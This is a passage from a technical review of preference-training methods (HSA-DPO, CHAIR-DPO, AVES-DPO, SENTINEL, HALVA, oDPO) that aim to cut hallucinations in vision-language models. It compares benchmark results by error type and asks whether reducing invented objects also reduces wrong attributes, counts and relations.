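The weighting also affects errors that the detector misses. In ordinary DPO, the words that two answers share before they first differ cancel out of the loss. In HSA-DPO, they cancel only if S is 1, and otherwise (1 − S) times their log-probability ratio remains. If S is 0.6, training raises the probability of the shared words, including any wrong colour that the detector missed. If S is above 1, training lowers the probability of the shared words, including the correct ones.

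It is doubtful that the weighting matters much in practice. After ordinary DPO on the same pairs, 6.7% of Object HalBench descriptions contained an invented object, against 5.3% after HSA-DPO, a difference of four descriptions out of 300. Xiao and colleagues don't break down the ordinary DPO results by error type, so it is unclear whether the weighting limited improvement on attributes. The weighting is unlikely to explain the weak result on relations, because the severity scale rates a misplaced background object as moderate and a drastic error about a key relationship as major.

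### The change in each question type

The AMBER comparison covers six categories, but the attributes category pools the questions about state, number and action, so there are only five separate results. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) lists F1 scores for untrained LLaVA-1.5 13B, which give a starting level. They come from a different test run, so Xiao and colleagues' own baseline may differ somewhat.

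| Type | What AMBER asks | F1 before training | Gain with HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | whether an absent object is there | 78.5 | among the two largest |
| Number | whether there are a given number of objects | 74.2 | among the two largest |
| State | whether an object has a given colour, shape, etc. | 66.0 | some |
| Action | whether a person or animal does something | 82.2 | small |
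| Relation | whether two objects are in direct contact | 44.9 | small |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that relation and action scores improved little because the preference data contained few relationship errors and because relations are harder to correct than objects. If they are right about the data, the result is evidence against transfer, because training on thousands of pairs that mostly corrected other kinds of error did little for relations.

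The HSA-DPO paper does not report how many errors of each type its training pairs contain. A count based on the detector's tags would be unreliable, because the detector recognised only 9 of the 19 relationship errors in the test. Relationship errors are not rare in these models' output. They made up 19 of the 81 faulty segments in that test (though the segments may have been selected to cover all three types), and positions accounted for a fifth of the human corrections in *RLHF-V*. If the training pairs contain few relationship errors, the labeling may have missed them.

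Another explanation is that AMBER's relation questions are only about contact. In the example that Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4, the relationship error is placing a racket in a woman's right hand instead of her left, but she is touching the racket either way. A model could learn to tell left from right from such corrections without getting better at AMBER's relation questions.

A lack of room for improvement might explain the small gain on action, which started at 82.2, but not the one on relation. The relation score of 44.9 is lower than the F1 of about 59 that a model would get by always answering "no". That estimate is based on the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues published for several models, which imply that the correct answer to about 41% of the relation questions is "no".

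The large gain on number may not be evidence of transfer, even though GPT-4 had no tag for wrong numbers. Xiao and colleagues treat number, like existence, as a kind of object error, and the detector may have done the same. AMBER's number questions are also worded almost like its existence questions ("Are there three dogs in this image?"), though counting objects is a different task from detecting whether they are present. The gain on state is not evidence of transfer, because attribute errors had their own tag and the training targeted them directly.

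### Invented objects against wider measures

The reductions in invented objects are large. The table compares LLaVA-1.5 before and after HSA-DPO.

| Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object (CHAIRs, %) | 46.3 | 5.3 | −88.6% |
| Object HalBench, wrong object mentions (CHAIRi, %) | 22.6 | 3.2 | −85.8% |
| AMBER, descriptions with an invented object (%) | 36.4 | 13.4 | −63.2% |
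| AMBER coverage (%) | 51.0 | 47.3 | −7.3% |
| POPE adversarial F1 | 84.5 | 84.9 | +0.5% |
| Severity of errors, as rated by GPT-4V (0 to 3) | 0.796 | 0.620 | −22.1% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the scores. Xiao and colleagues claim reductions of 76.3% for CHAIRs and 36.1% for the AMBER rate, but their results table implies larger ones.

Xiao and colleagues probably copied the "before" scores instead of testing the untrained model themselves. The CHAIRs figure is identical to the one Yu and colleagues reported for the 13B model, and all four AMBER description scores are identical to those Wang and colleagues published for LLaVA-1.5. Part of the fall could therefore come from a different prompt or length limit.

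GPT-4V's severity ratings are the only measure in the table that covers every type of error in what the model writes, and they fell much less than the object scores. Major errors count most in these ratings, so removing invented objects should lower them a lot. The answers also became 19% shorter. This alone could explain most of the fall if the rating adds up the errors in an answer, but not if it averages over sentences.

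Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model, on about 6,000 pairs built from its own answers. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 36.0% to 11.0%, and coverage barely changed (53.2% to 52.4%). For this model they report MMHal-Bench scores by category, which GPT-4 assigns on a scale from 0 to 6:

| MMHal-Bench category | Qwen-VL-Chat | With HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
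| Attribute | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Relation | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Counting | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Comparison | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial object (absent from the image) | 3.42 | 3.33 |

The order is nearly the reverse of the one on AMBER. The score for relations rose, while the scores for counting and for questions about absent objects fell. Each category has only twelve questions, so one or two answers could produce any of these changes, and they do not establish that counting got worse. They are still a reason not to assume that HSA-DPO generally improves existence and number most and relations least, since that ranking comes from one model on one benchmark.

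### A retraining on the released pairs

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B on the 8,386 pairs released by Xiao and colleagues, making one pass over the data instead of two. Besides ordinary DPO and HSA-DPO, they tried two versions with filtered pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini judged each pair, and a pair stayed in if either model approved it. LLaVA-1.5 7B tried to repair the better answer in each rejected pair, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether the repair was good enough. The filtered versions use severity differently from HSA-DPO, requiring a wider gap between the better and the worse answer when the errors are more severe.

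| Training of LLaVA-1.5 7B | CHAIRs (%) | AMBER, descriptions with an invented object (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | POPE adversarial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 | 83.9 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 83.9 |
| Filtered pairs, judges without examples | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 | 83.9 |
| Filtered pairs, judges with two examples | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 | no valid result |

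HSA-DPO cut CHAIRs by 28% here, compared with 89% in the original experiment. The smaller model, the shorter training and the borrowed baseline could all contribute to the gap. The source of the training answers could also contribute. Xiao and colleagues built Qwen-VL-Chat's preference pairs from its own answers. If they did the same for LLaVA-1.5 13B, the 7B model here was trained on the 13B model's mistakes rather than its own.

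Severity weighting again made no visible difference. Ordinary DPO and HSA-DPO scored 0.3 points apart on CHAIRs, a difference of one description if the test used the usual 300 images. Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat any run with a different random seed, so small differences between the trained versions are not meaningful. They also did not run AMBER's yes/no questions, so the breakdown by error type has not been replicated.

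Both judges rejected 568 of the 8,386 pairs (7%) when the prompt contained no examples, and 1,254 (15%) when it contained two. In one of those examples, the worse answer mentions a child with a red umbrella and a dog nearby, but the image supports neither the dog nor the colour. The better answer mentions only a child holding an umbrella, and the prompt tells the judge to approve it. A model trained on a pair like this learns to leave out the colour, not to get it right. Alqahtani and colleagues wrote the example for the judges, so it does not show how common such pairs are in the released data, but coverage was lower after every version of the training, which is consistent with models learning to leave details out.

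### What yes/no questions reveal about descriptions

Xiao and colleagues trained on descriptions and reasoning answers but measured the error types with yes/no questions. Existence is the only type they measured both in generated text and with yes/no questions, and their results suggest that the two measures can give different results.

The POPE score stayed nearly constant because a rise in recall, from 78.8% to 90.1%, offset a fall in precision, from 91.0% to 80.2%. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.0%. Since half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, the recall and precision figures imply that the model wrongly said "yes" to about 8% of absent objects before HSA-DPO training and about 22% after. So training made the model invent far fewer objects in its descriptions but made it much more likely to say an absent object was present when asked about it.

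This is also hard to reconcile with the gain on AMBER. AMBER's existence questions take the same form as POPE's, but the true answer on AMBER is always "no", so the F1 score can rise only if the model says "no" to absent objects more often. On adversarial POPE, it did so less often. The absent objects are chosen differently in the two benchmarks, which may explain part of the conflict, and the untrained model's POPE scores may come from an earlier paper with differently worded prompts. In the retraining by Alqahtani and colleagues, the rate of wrong "yes" answers on POPE instead fell slightly with HSA-DPO, from about 8.9% to 8.0%.

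When a model answers a yes/no question, it only has to judge the claim it is given, but when it writes a description, it chooses what to mention, and each sentence influences the next. An experiment in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* illustrates the difference. LLaVA-1.5 7B proposed five versions of each sentence, and a separate object detector helped pick one without invented objects before the model continued. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%. Because this involved no training, the model would have answered every yes/no question exactly as before.

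Xiao and colleagues report only F1 for attributes and relations, so some of the gains could come from the model answering "no" more often. Even a real gain in accuracy would not show how often the model writes a wrong colour when nobody asks about colour. Its descriptions could also put fewer things on the wrong side, despite the small gain on contact questions.

Counting the errors of each type in descriptions from before and after training would give better evidence than either benchmark. Xiao and colleagues had a detector built for that purpose, but it correctly tagged only 7 of 22 attribute errors, so people would have had to sort the errors.

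## Training signals limited to a short list of objects

The labelers in RLAIF-V and HSA-DPO could detect a wrong colour, though they often missed it. Some cheaper pipelines instead use an object detector, which finds only known kinds of object in an image, and they don't check the rest of the answer.

### CHAIR as a training signal

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, use the CHAIR metric to label preference data. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, takes images and prompts from LLaVA-Instruct-665k, a public collection of conversations about images, and has the model being trained answer each prompt twice. DETR, an object detector, lists the objects in the image, and the method treats that list as correct. A program then finds the object names in each answer, using CHAIR's synonyms, and computes CHAIRi,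 here the share of object mentions that match nothing on the detector's list. The answer with the lower score becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and pairs with equal scores are dropped. The method then trains the model on the remaining pairs with standard DPO.

The detector's vocabulary is the 80 COCO categories. They include bus, car, dog, bench and frisbee, but not tree, building, window or shoe, so an answer gets no penalty for inventing a tree. The detector can also miss a small car in the background, and then an answer that correctly mentions the car may rank below one that doesn't.

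CHAIRi counts repeated mentions, so naming a real object again also improves (lowers) the score. An answer that mentions a real bus three times and an invented car once scores 1/4, while "a bus and a car" scores 1/2.

Dropping the ties removed nearly 90% of the data, leaving about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE 8B, a similar model built on a different language model. The dropped pairs include any two answers that name the same objects and differ only in a colour, a position, a number or the wording of a sign. Those pairs would have been the clearest training examples for such errors. Keeping them doesn't help, because the method then has to pick the preferred answer at random.

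The table gives the percentage of descriptions with an invented object, before and after the strongest version of the training. The relative reductions are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Object names it recognises | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Relative fall | LLaVA-MORE 8B | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 80 | 47.4 → 8.6 | 82% | 50.5 → 9.2 | 82% |
| CHAIR on 500 COCO images | 80 | 50.6 → 14.4 | 72% | 51.2 → 11.8 | 77% |
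| AMBER descriptions | 337 | 35.0 → 14.7 | 58% | 38.4 → 14.2 | 63% |

The falls are larger on the two tests that share their 80 names with the training signal. AMBER's rate still fell by more than half, so the training may also have reduced inventions that the detector has no name for. The comparison is rough, since the tests use different images and AMBER's longer list also contains everyday objects. (The trained models also named fewer of the objects that were really there.)

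Compagnoni and colleagues ran only the description half of AMBER and published no scores by error type. Their closest measure is the perception total on MME, which combines ten subtasks, including colour, count, position and reading text. After training, it rose from 1474 to 1519 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and fell from 1532 to 1413 for LLaVA-MORE 8B. Both models had cut invented objects by 82% on Object HalBench, so that reduction is evidently a poor predictor of changes in the rest of perception. The totals do not show which subtasks changed.

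### How a wrong colour can win

Suppose an image shows a blue bus and no car, and the model gives two answers, "a red bus" and "a blue bus and a car". The first mentions one object, which is in the image, and scores 0. The second mentions two objects, one of them invented, and scores 1/2. CHAIR-DPO therefore trains the model to prefer "a red bus".

The DPO loss compares whole answers and has no information about which word decided the score. Let *r*(*w*) be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to word *w*, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it, each time with the preceding words of that answer. The first word, "a", is the same in both answers and cancels out. The quantity inside σ is then

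$$\beta\,\big[\,r(\text{red})-r(\text{blue})-r(\text{car})+\dots\big],$$

where the dots stand for the remaining words. At the start of training, "red", "blue" and "car" all have the same weight in the gradient. The loss pushes "red" up and "blue" down as hard as it pushes "car" down. In the dog and bench pair, the wrong colours cancelled out just as "a" does here, but in the bus pair the training rewards the wrong colour.

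One such pair does little harm if other pairs have the opposite effect. The overall effect on colour depends on whether the better answers contain more or fewer colour errors than the worse ones, on average over the whole dataset. If colour errors are unrelated to object errors, the average difference is zero, and the training puts no direct pressure on colour. If the model tends to get colours wrong in the same answers in which it invents objects, the better answers will contain fewer colour errors, and the training will help with colours even though the check covers only objects.

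But the training signal can also favour answers with more attribute errors, because the choice of objects affects how much an answer says about each of them. For example, a model might produce two styles of answer. One lists eight objects, one of them invented, and states two colours. The other describes three real objects and states six colours. If the model gets 20% of colours wrong in either style, the first has 0.4 colour errors on average and the second has 1.2. The second style scores better on CHAIRi, with 0 against 1/8. Training on these pairs would move the model towards answers with three times as many colour errors, although its error rate per colour would not change.

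Compagnoni and colleagues do not measure which of these effects is stronger, but in their published examples, training changes both the objects and the details in the captions. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 7B's caption for an image of a woman painting a wall describes the wall as green, mentions a couch, and invents two people and a chair. After training, the caption leaves out the invented people and chair, but also the couch and the word "green", and it adds the woman's glasses. In another example, LLaVA-MORE 8B describes a red double-decker bus on a desert road both before and after training, but the trained version leaves out four invented people and two invented benches. CHAIRi checks only objects, so it would have been the same if both captions had called the bus blue.

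### A verifier for 148 objects and 38 attribute terms

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) extended the checks to attributes and relations. Its method, AVES-DPO, starts with LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions of COCO images. A parser breaks each description into objects, attributes and relations, and a verifier checks those on its lists.

The object list contains COCO's 80 names and 68 frequent ones from GQA, another annotated image dataset, including tree, window and shoe. Two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, check the image for each object. If they disagree, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, check the image, and the object is labelled only if these two agree. The Qwen models also check attributes and relations, but only for objects that have already passed. When both find an attribute or relation wrong, each chooses a replacement of the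 same kind, such as another colour for a wrong colour, and the method uses it only if the two choices match.

LLaVA-1.5 then corrects its own description. It first removes or replaces whatever the verifier rejected, then adds missing visual details, with an instruction not to mention the rejected objects again. The verifier checks the longer text, and if it finds an error, the model tries again, up to three times for the 7B model and five for the 13B. Lim and colleagues discard samples that still fail. They pair each text that passes with the original description and train on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

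The model rewrites the text itself because text from a stronger model also differs in style, which makes the pairs harder to learn from. The training cut the share of COCO descriptions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2%, while training on an equal number of GPT-4V responses cut it only to 38.4%.

Of the 38 attribute terms, 23 are colours. The rest are four postures (standing, sitting, lying, sleeping), eight conditions (open, closed, empty, full, wet, dry, cut, uncut) and three materials (wooden, metal, brick). The list has no sizes, shapes or patterns, and no glass, plastic or leather. A description could therefore call a small round table large and square without the verifier detecting the error.

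The relation list has 17 entries, including one duplicate. It covers position ("behind") and posture relative to something else ("leaning on"), but not holding, wearing or riding.

The verifier does not check counts, and Lim and colleagues exclude scenes that contain several objects of the same class. It does not check text either. The object list includes "license plate" and "letter", so the verifier can confirm that a plate is there but not that the model has read it correctly.

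Even for errors on the lists, most of the checks are on objects. Building the 7B training set of 5,200 pairs involved checking 19,610 objects (85% of the checks), 2,562 attributes (11%) and 897 relations (4%). That is roughly one attribute for every two pairs and one relation for every six.

Lim and colleagues report that, for the 13B model, 34.3% of the checked objects, 20.5% of the checked attributes and 41.9% of the checked relations were wrong. If these rates apply to all the checks in the model's training set, the verifier found about 5,800 wrong objects, 590 wrong attributes and 460 wrong relations. Relations have the highest error rate but supply the fewest corrections because the verifier checks so few of them.

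### Results by error type

The improvements do not correspond to the number of checks. The table shows the accuracy Lim and colleagues measured on AMBER's yes/no questions before and after the training.

| AMBER question type | What the verifier checked | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 148 objects | 87.4 → 90.6 | 83.8 → 82.6 |
| State | 38 terms, mostly colours | 75.3 → 79.1 | 80.0 → 76.0 |
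| Number | nothing | 80.7 → 81.0 | 84.8 → 84.8 |
| Action | a few postures | 84.2 → 87.0 | 85.7 → 87.8 |
| Relation | 16 terms | 58.5 → 66.6 | 63.0 → 77.5 |
| All questions | | 78.8 → 82.3 | 80.4 → 80.4 |

Relations had the fewest checks and improved most in both models. If about 41% of the true answers are "no", as estimated earlier, a model that always said "yes" would score about 59%. Both trained models beat that, so the improvement looks real, though a better balance between "yes" and "no" could still account for part of it. The improvement also makes it harder to blame HSA-DPO's weak result on scarce relation data alone.

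This result is probably not transfer, though, because the training included corrections to relations. Several terms on the list, such as "sitting on" and "leaning on", describe contact, which AMBER's relation questions also cover. Lim and colleagues did not train a version with object checks only, so it is not known how much the other checks contributed.

The verifier never checked number, and accuracy on number questions barely changed in either model, as one would expect if training reduces only the errors it targets. The state results are harder to explain, because the attribute terms cover colour, which is a large part of AMBER's state questions, yet accuracy rose by 3.8 points in the smaller model and fell by 4.0 in the larger one.

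The results on MME are less favourable. The 7B model's scores for colour and position did not change, and its count score fell slightly, from 158.3 to 153.3. The 13B model had the largest gain on AMBER's contact questions, but its MME score for position fell from 120 to 100. Its scores also fell from 170 to 155 for colour, from 153.3 to 140 for count and from 132.5 to 72.5 for reading text.

Lim and colleagues suggest that the 13B model became more conservative, and point out that parts of MME depend on outside knowledge. The need for outside knowledge may explain the model's losses on celebrities and artworks, but naming a colour or a position doesn't require any.

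On MMHal-Bench, the 7B model's score for counting fell from 2.33 to 0.83 out of 6, while its scores for attributes and relations rose by about half a point or less. Lim and colleagues tested three other trained versions of the same model, which scored between 1.08 and 1.42 on counting, also below the untrained model. These drops are weak evidence that preference training damages counting, because all four comparisons use the same untrained run on the same twelve questions, and a few lucky answers in that run would produce the same pattern.

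### Open-vocabulary checking

SENTINEL, the training method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, uses the same two detectors as AVES-DPO but has no fixed list of object names. The detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, are open-vocabulary, which means they take a noun as a query and search the image for it. The model generates several versions of its next sentence. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it names an object that neither detector finds, and as safe if both detectors find every object in it. SENTINEL ignores objects that only one detector finds. It then trains the model on pairs of one safe and one hallucinated sentence that continue the same description.

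In one comparison, 52.7% of Object HalBench descriptions contained invented objects without training. Training on Grounding DINO's results alone lowered this to 14.3%, and training on YOLO-World's alone lowered it to 12.3%. Using both detectors lowered it to 6.6%, about half the rate with either one, and the full method reached 4.3%.

SENTINEL has an open vocabulary, but only for nouns. Its parser turns "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" into four statements: the cat is little, the cat is black, the cat sits on the chair, and the chair is next to the table. SENTINEL keeps only "cat", "chair" and "table" and discards the size, the colour and both relations, although they were available to check. It then filters out nouns for quantities, shapes, states and communication.

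The table shows which errors in the dog and bench caption each pipeline could detect if its checkers made no mistakes. It includes RLAIF-V, which does not use a list, for comparison.

| Pipeline | Nouns covered | "frisbee" | "brown", "red" | "to the left of" | "two" | "OPEN" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | 80 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| SENTINEL | open | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AVES-DPO | 148 | yes | yes | depends on the parser | no | no |
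| RLAIF-V | open | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(AVES-DPO's list has "on the left side of" and "standing to the left of", but the dogs are sitting.)

A longer list of nouns can even create more pairs like the one with the red bus. For example, the two answers might be "a red bus" and "a blue bus and a lamppost" for an image of a blue bus with no lamppost. CHAIR-DPO's list doesn't include lampposts, so it scores both answers 0 and drops the pair. An open-vocabulary checker would detect the invented lamppost and rank "a red bus" higher. Training on that pair discourages inventing the lamppost but also rewards the wrong colour.

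Open-vocabulary metrics have the same limit. OpenCHAIR, as *AdaIAT* (2026) describes it, extracts the objects from a caption and has a language model judge each one as real, hallucinated or uncertain. The score is

$$C_O=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{hallucinated objects}+\text{real objects}},$$

so uncertain objects do not count at all. This metric can penalise the lamppost, which CHAIR cannot, but "a red bus" still gets a perfect score.

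SENTINEL's open vocabulary may not have made much difference even for nouns. On AMBER, which has a longer list of objects, SENTINEL reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with an invented object from 35.5% to 14.6%, and CHAIR-DPO, which uses 80 object names, reduced it from 35.0% to 14.7%. This is not a controlled test of the vocabulary, because SENTINEL needed only 8,600 pairs, against 70,000 for CHAIR-DPO, and the methods differ in other ways.

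Results for other types of error are mixed. After SENTINEL training, accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, stayed at 58.2% for the 7B model and slipped from 61.2% to 61.0% for the 13B model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* reports higher F1 scores in all six of AMBER's categories. Lim and colleagues retested the released SENTINEL models and measured accuracy instead of F1. The table gives the change in percentage points from the same models before SENTINEL training.

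| AMBER question type | SENTINEL 7B | SENTINEL 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| State | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| Number | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| Action | +3.4 | −0.2 |
| Relation | −9.8 | +2.6 |

The 7B model's accuracy on relations fell from 58.5% to 48.7%, towards the roughly 41% that a model would get by always answering "no". This drop is compatible with the F1 result if the model now answers "no" more often, which can raise AMBER's F1 while accuracy falls. The test setup may also matter, since the untrained 7B model's overall accuracy was 71.5% in the original experiment and 78.8% in the new one.

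There is little evidence that a longer list of nouns reduces errors about anything other than objects. The 7B model's gains of two to three points on state, number and action might be transfer from object training, but they mostly disappear in the 13B model. They also come from training on objects in general, and no experiment has compared a short list with a long one on the same answers and scored each error type. Since SENTINEL's parser already produces statements such as "the cat is black", checking those statements would be a more direct way to reduce wrong colours than adding more nouns.

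## Training on objects alone and testing on other errors

SENTINEL checks only nouns, and its effect on other errors was mixed. Two other methods also target invented objects, and their developers report improvements on other kinds of error. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) introduced HALVA, which trains a model to prefer correct phrases to altered ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced oDPO, which trains a model to assign a lower probability to an answer when the object it mentions has been removed from the image. Neither method limits its training to objects, so these results don't show whether training on objects alone reduces other errors.

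### HALVA's phrase-level loss

Sarkar and colleagues had Gemini, Google's vision-language model, write a correct answer about each image using the image and its Visual Genome annotations. Gemini then rewrote the answer with false details, without access to the image. For about 9,000 answers, it chose replacements from words that often occur together with the original object. For about 11,000, it generated a similar object itself. The AI feedback consists of these pairs of Gemini-written answers rather than judgments of LLaVA-1.5's output.

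In a shortened example, the correct answer is "A young man in a white shirt" and the altered one is "A young woman in a black dress". The loss compares "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress":

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

P(*c_i*) is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th correct phrase after the words before it, P(*h_i*) is the corresponding probability for the altered phrase, and *N* is the number of altered phrases. A pair of phrases contributes log 2, about 0.69, if both are equally probable, and about 0.11 if the correct phrase is nine times as probable. A second term in the loss penalises the model when its word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy.

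DPO on the same pair would also count the words "in a", because they follow "man" in one answer and "woman" in the other, so they do not cancel out. HALVA's loss excludes them and, as long as Gemini's correct answers are accurate, also avoids the red bus problem, where DPO rewards a wrong colour that appears in the better answer.

The results also depend on the training loss. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced the phrase-level loss with HA-DPO's whole-answer loss and kept the same data, the model's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions was 77.7 instead of 83.4. Its total on MME's four usual subtasks was 631.7, lower than the 648.3 it scored before this training.

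### What Gemini altered

The instructions to Gemini list only objects to replace, but its rewrites change much more. In one published pair, the correct answer describes a young male skateboarder in a white shirt and blue jeans. The altered version describes a woman on rollerblades in a black dress and red sneakers, and moves the scene from a skate park to a roller rink. Sarkar and colleagues list attributes, actions and locations among the altered details, and Google Research describes the method as altering objects and "object-related attributes".

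The wrong colours usually appear with a wrong object, but they still train the model on colour. The model predicts "white" or "black" before "shirt" or "dress", so the loss directly rewards the colour that matches the image. Not every rewrite changes the colour. In one example, black smartphones become black tablets. One pair also changes the words on a sign, from "results" to "outcome".

HALVA's training set also contains 1,510 yes/no questions, about 7% of the total, with the wrong answer as the altered phrase. Of the four published examples, one asks whether there are nine benches, and the other three ask whether an object or person is on the left side of a bed, a table or the image. HALVA therefore trains directly on counts and positions too, so a gain on any of these types could come from that direct training rather than from training on objects.

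### HALVA's scores by error type

The table compares HALVA with the untrained models and with HA-DPO. AMBER scores are F1 scores, and each MME subtask is scored out of 200. HallusionBench is a yes/no test with visual illusions, charts and edited images. Its "yes" bias is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", so 0 is ideal.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | HA-DPO 7B | HALVA 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | HALVA 13B |
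|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER existence | 83.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.6 |
| AMBER attribute | 64.6 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 81.4 |
| AMBER relation | 65.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 | 45.0 | 73.5 |
| MME existence | 190.0 | 190.0 | 190.0 | 185.0 | 190.0 |
| MME count | 155.0 | 133.3 | 165.0 | 155.0 | 163.3 |
| MME position | 133.3 | 136.7 | 135.0 | 133.3 | 141.7 |
| MME colour | 170.0 | 158.3 | 175.0 | 170.0 | 180.0 |
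| HallusionBench accuracy (%) | 47.1 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| HallusionBench "yes" bias | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Attribute scores on AMBER rose by more than 11 points for both model sizes. Relation scores fell slightly for the 7B model but rose by 28.5 points for the 13B model, on the same questions where HSA-DPO gained little. HA-DPO gained a little on both attributes and relations in AMBER but lost ground on count and colour in MME, so its effect on attributes differed between the two benchmarks.

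The gains on HallusionBench are small. The 7B model improved by 1.9 points, or 21 questions out of 1,129, which was not statistically significant in the test Sarkar and colleagues used. Most of the gain came from the hard questions about edited images, where accuracy rose from 41.5% to 45.8%.

The training targeted invented objects but reduced them much less than the methods in earlier sections did. The share of COCO descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 41.4% in the 7B model and from 47.2% to 45.4% in the 13B model. On AMBER's descriptions, the 13B model's rate barely changed (30.5% to 30.4%), although its F1 on the yes/no questions rose by 13.4 points. This is surprising if both scores depend on how well the model perceives the image.

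General tests also show little sign of better perception. On VQA-v2, which has about 107,000 questions, many about colours and numbers, HALVA was as accurate as the base model at both sizes (78.5% and 80.0%). The 7B HALVA model's score barely changed on TextVQA and rose by one to two points on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, which use open-ended questions. HA-DPO lost 0.9 points on VQA-v2 and 1.6 on TextVQA. Both drops were significant by the same statistical test.

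Sarkar and colleagues also trained the 7B model on parts of the data, which helps to locate the source of the gains.

| Training data | COCO descriptions with an invented object (%) | AMBER F1, all questions | MME, four subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 74.7 | 648.3 |
| Descriptions only | 43.6 | 74.1 | 648.3 |
| Descriptions and half the yes/no questions | 43.2 | 82.4 | 641.0 |
| Descriptions and all the yes/no questions | 41.4 | 83.4 | 665.0 |

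Training on descriptions alone reduced invented objects but did not improve the other two totals. This is the closest HALVA comes to a test of transfer, and the result is negative even though the descriptions contained altered colours. Adding a few hundred yes/no questions produced most of the rise on AMBER. However, one run with a smaller sample of descriptions and no yes/no questions scored 79.8 on AMBER, which doesn't fit this pattern. A single run of each version is evidently not very reliable.

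### oDPO's pairs of images

An oDPO pair contains one answer and two images. He and colleagues take a question and a good answer, find the object that the text mentions most often, and erase it from the image with LaMa, a program that fills the gap with plausible background. With *q* for the question, *y* for the answer, *v* for the original image and *v′* for the edited one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q,v)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q,v')}\right)-\gamma\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q,v)}\right).$$

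The first term lowers the answer's probability on the edited image relative to the original. The second, with γ set to 1, keeps its probability on the original image high. (CHiP also trains on pairs of images, but with a noisy copy instead of a missing object.)

oDPO removes only objects from images, but it trains every word whose truth depends on the removed object. No training question is about whether an object is present. In the published example, the question is what colour the cat is, and the answer is that it is gray. Erasing the cat also erases its colour, so the model can lower the loss by making "gray" depend more on the cat's pixels.

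He and colleagues used about 19,000 examples and compared oDPO with standard DPO on the same data. For the 7B model they report these MMHal-Bench scores, from 0 to 6:

| Question category | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Standard DPO | oDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial object | 1.17 | 1.67 | 3.08 |
| Attribute | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Comparison | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Counting | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Spatial relation | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
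| Environment | 3.08 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| Holistic description | 1.75 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Other | 1.08 | 1.58 | 0.92 |

Half of the total gain comes from questions about absent objects. Each category has twelve questions, so the attribute gain is four points across twelve answers, and the counting gain is one point on one answer. Standard DPO raised the attribute score nearly as much, although it barely reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects (from 53.3% to 50.7%, compared with 34.3% for oDPO). The attribute gain is therefore poor evidence that inventing fewer objects leads to fewer wrong attributes.

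Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 71.5% to 80.2%. If only the answers about existence had improved, accuracy on those questions would have had to rise by about 25 points, from 71% (taken from the existence F1 that Wang and colleagues published for the same model) to roughly 96%. HALVA did not reach that level, so answers about attributes or relations probably improved too. But the model also became more inclined to say "no". By the calculation used for RLAIF-V, correct "no" answers rose from about 41% to 52% of all questions, while correct "yes" answers fell from about 31% to 28%.

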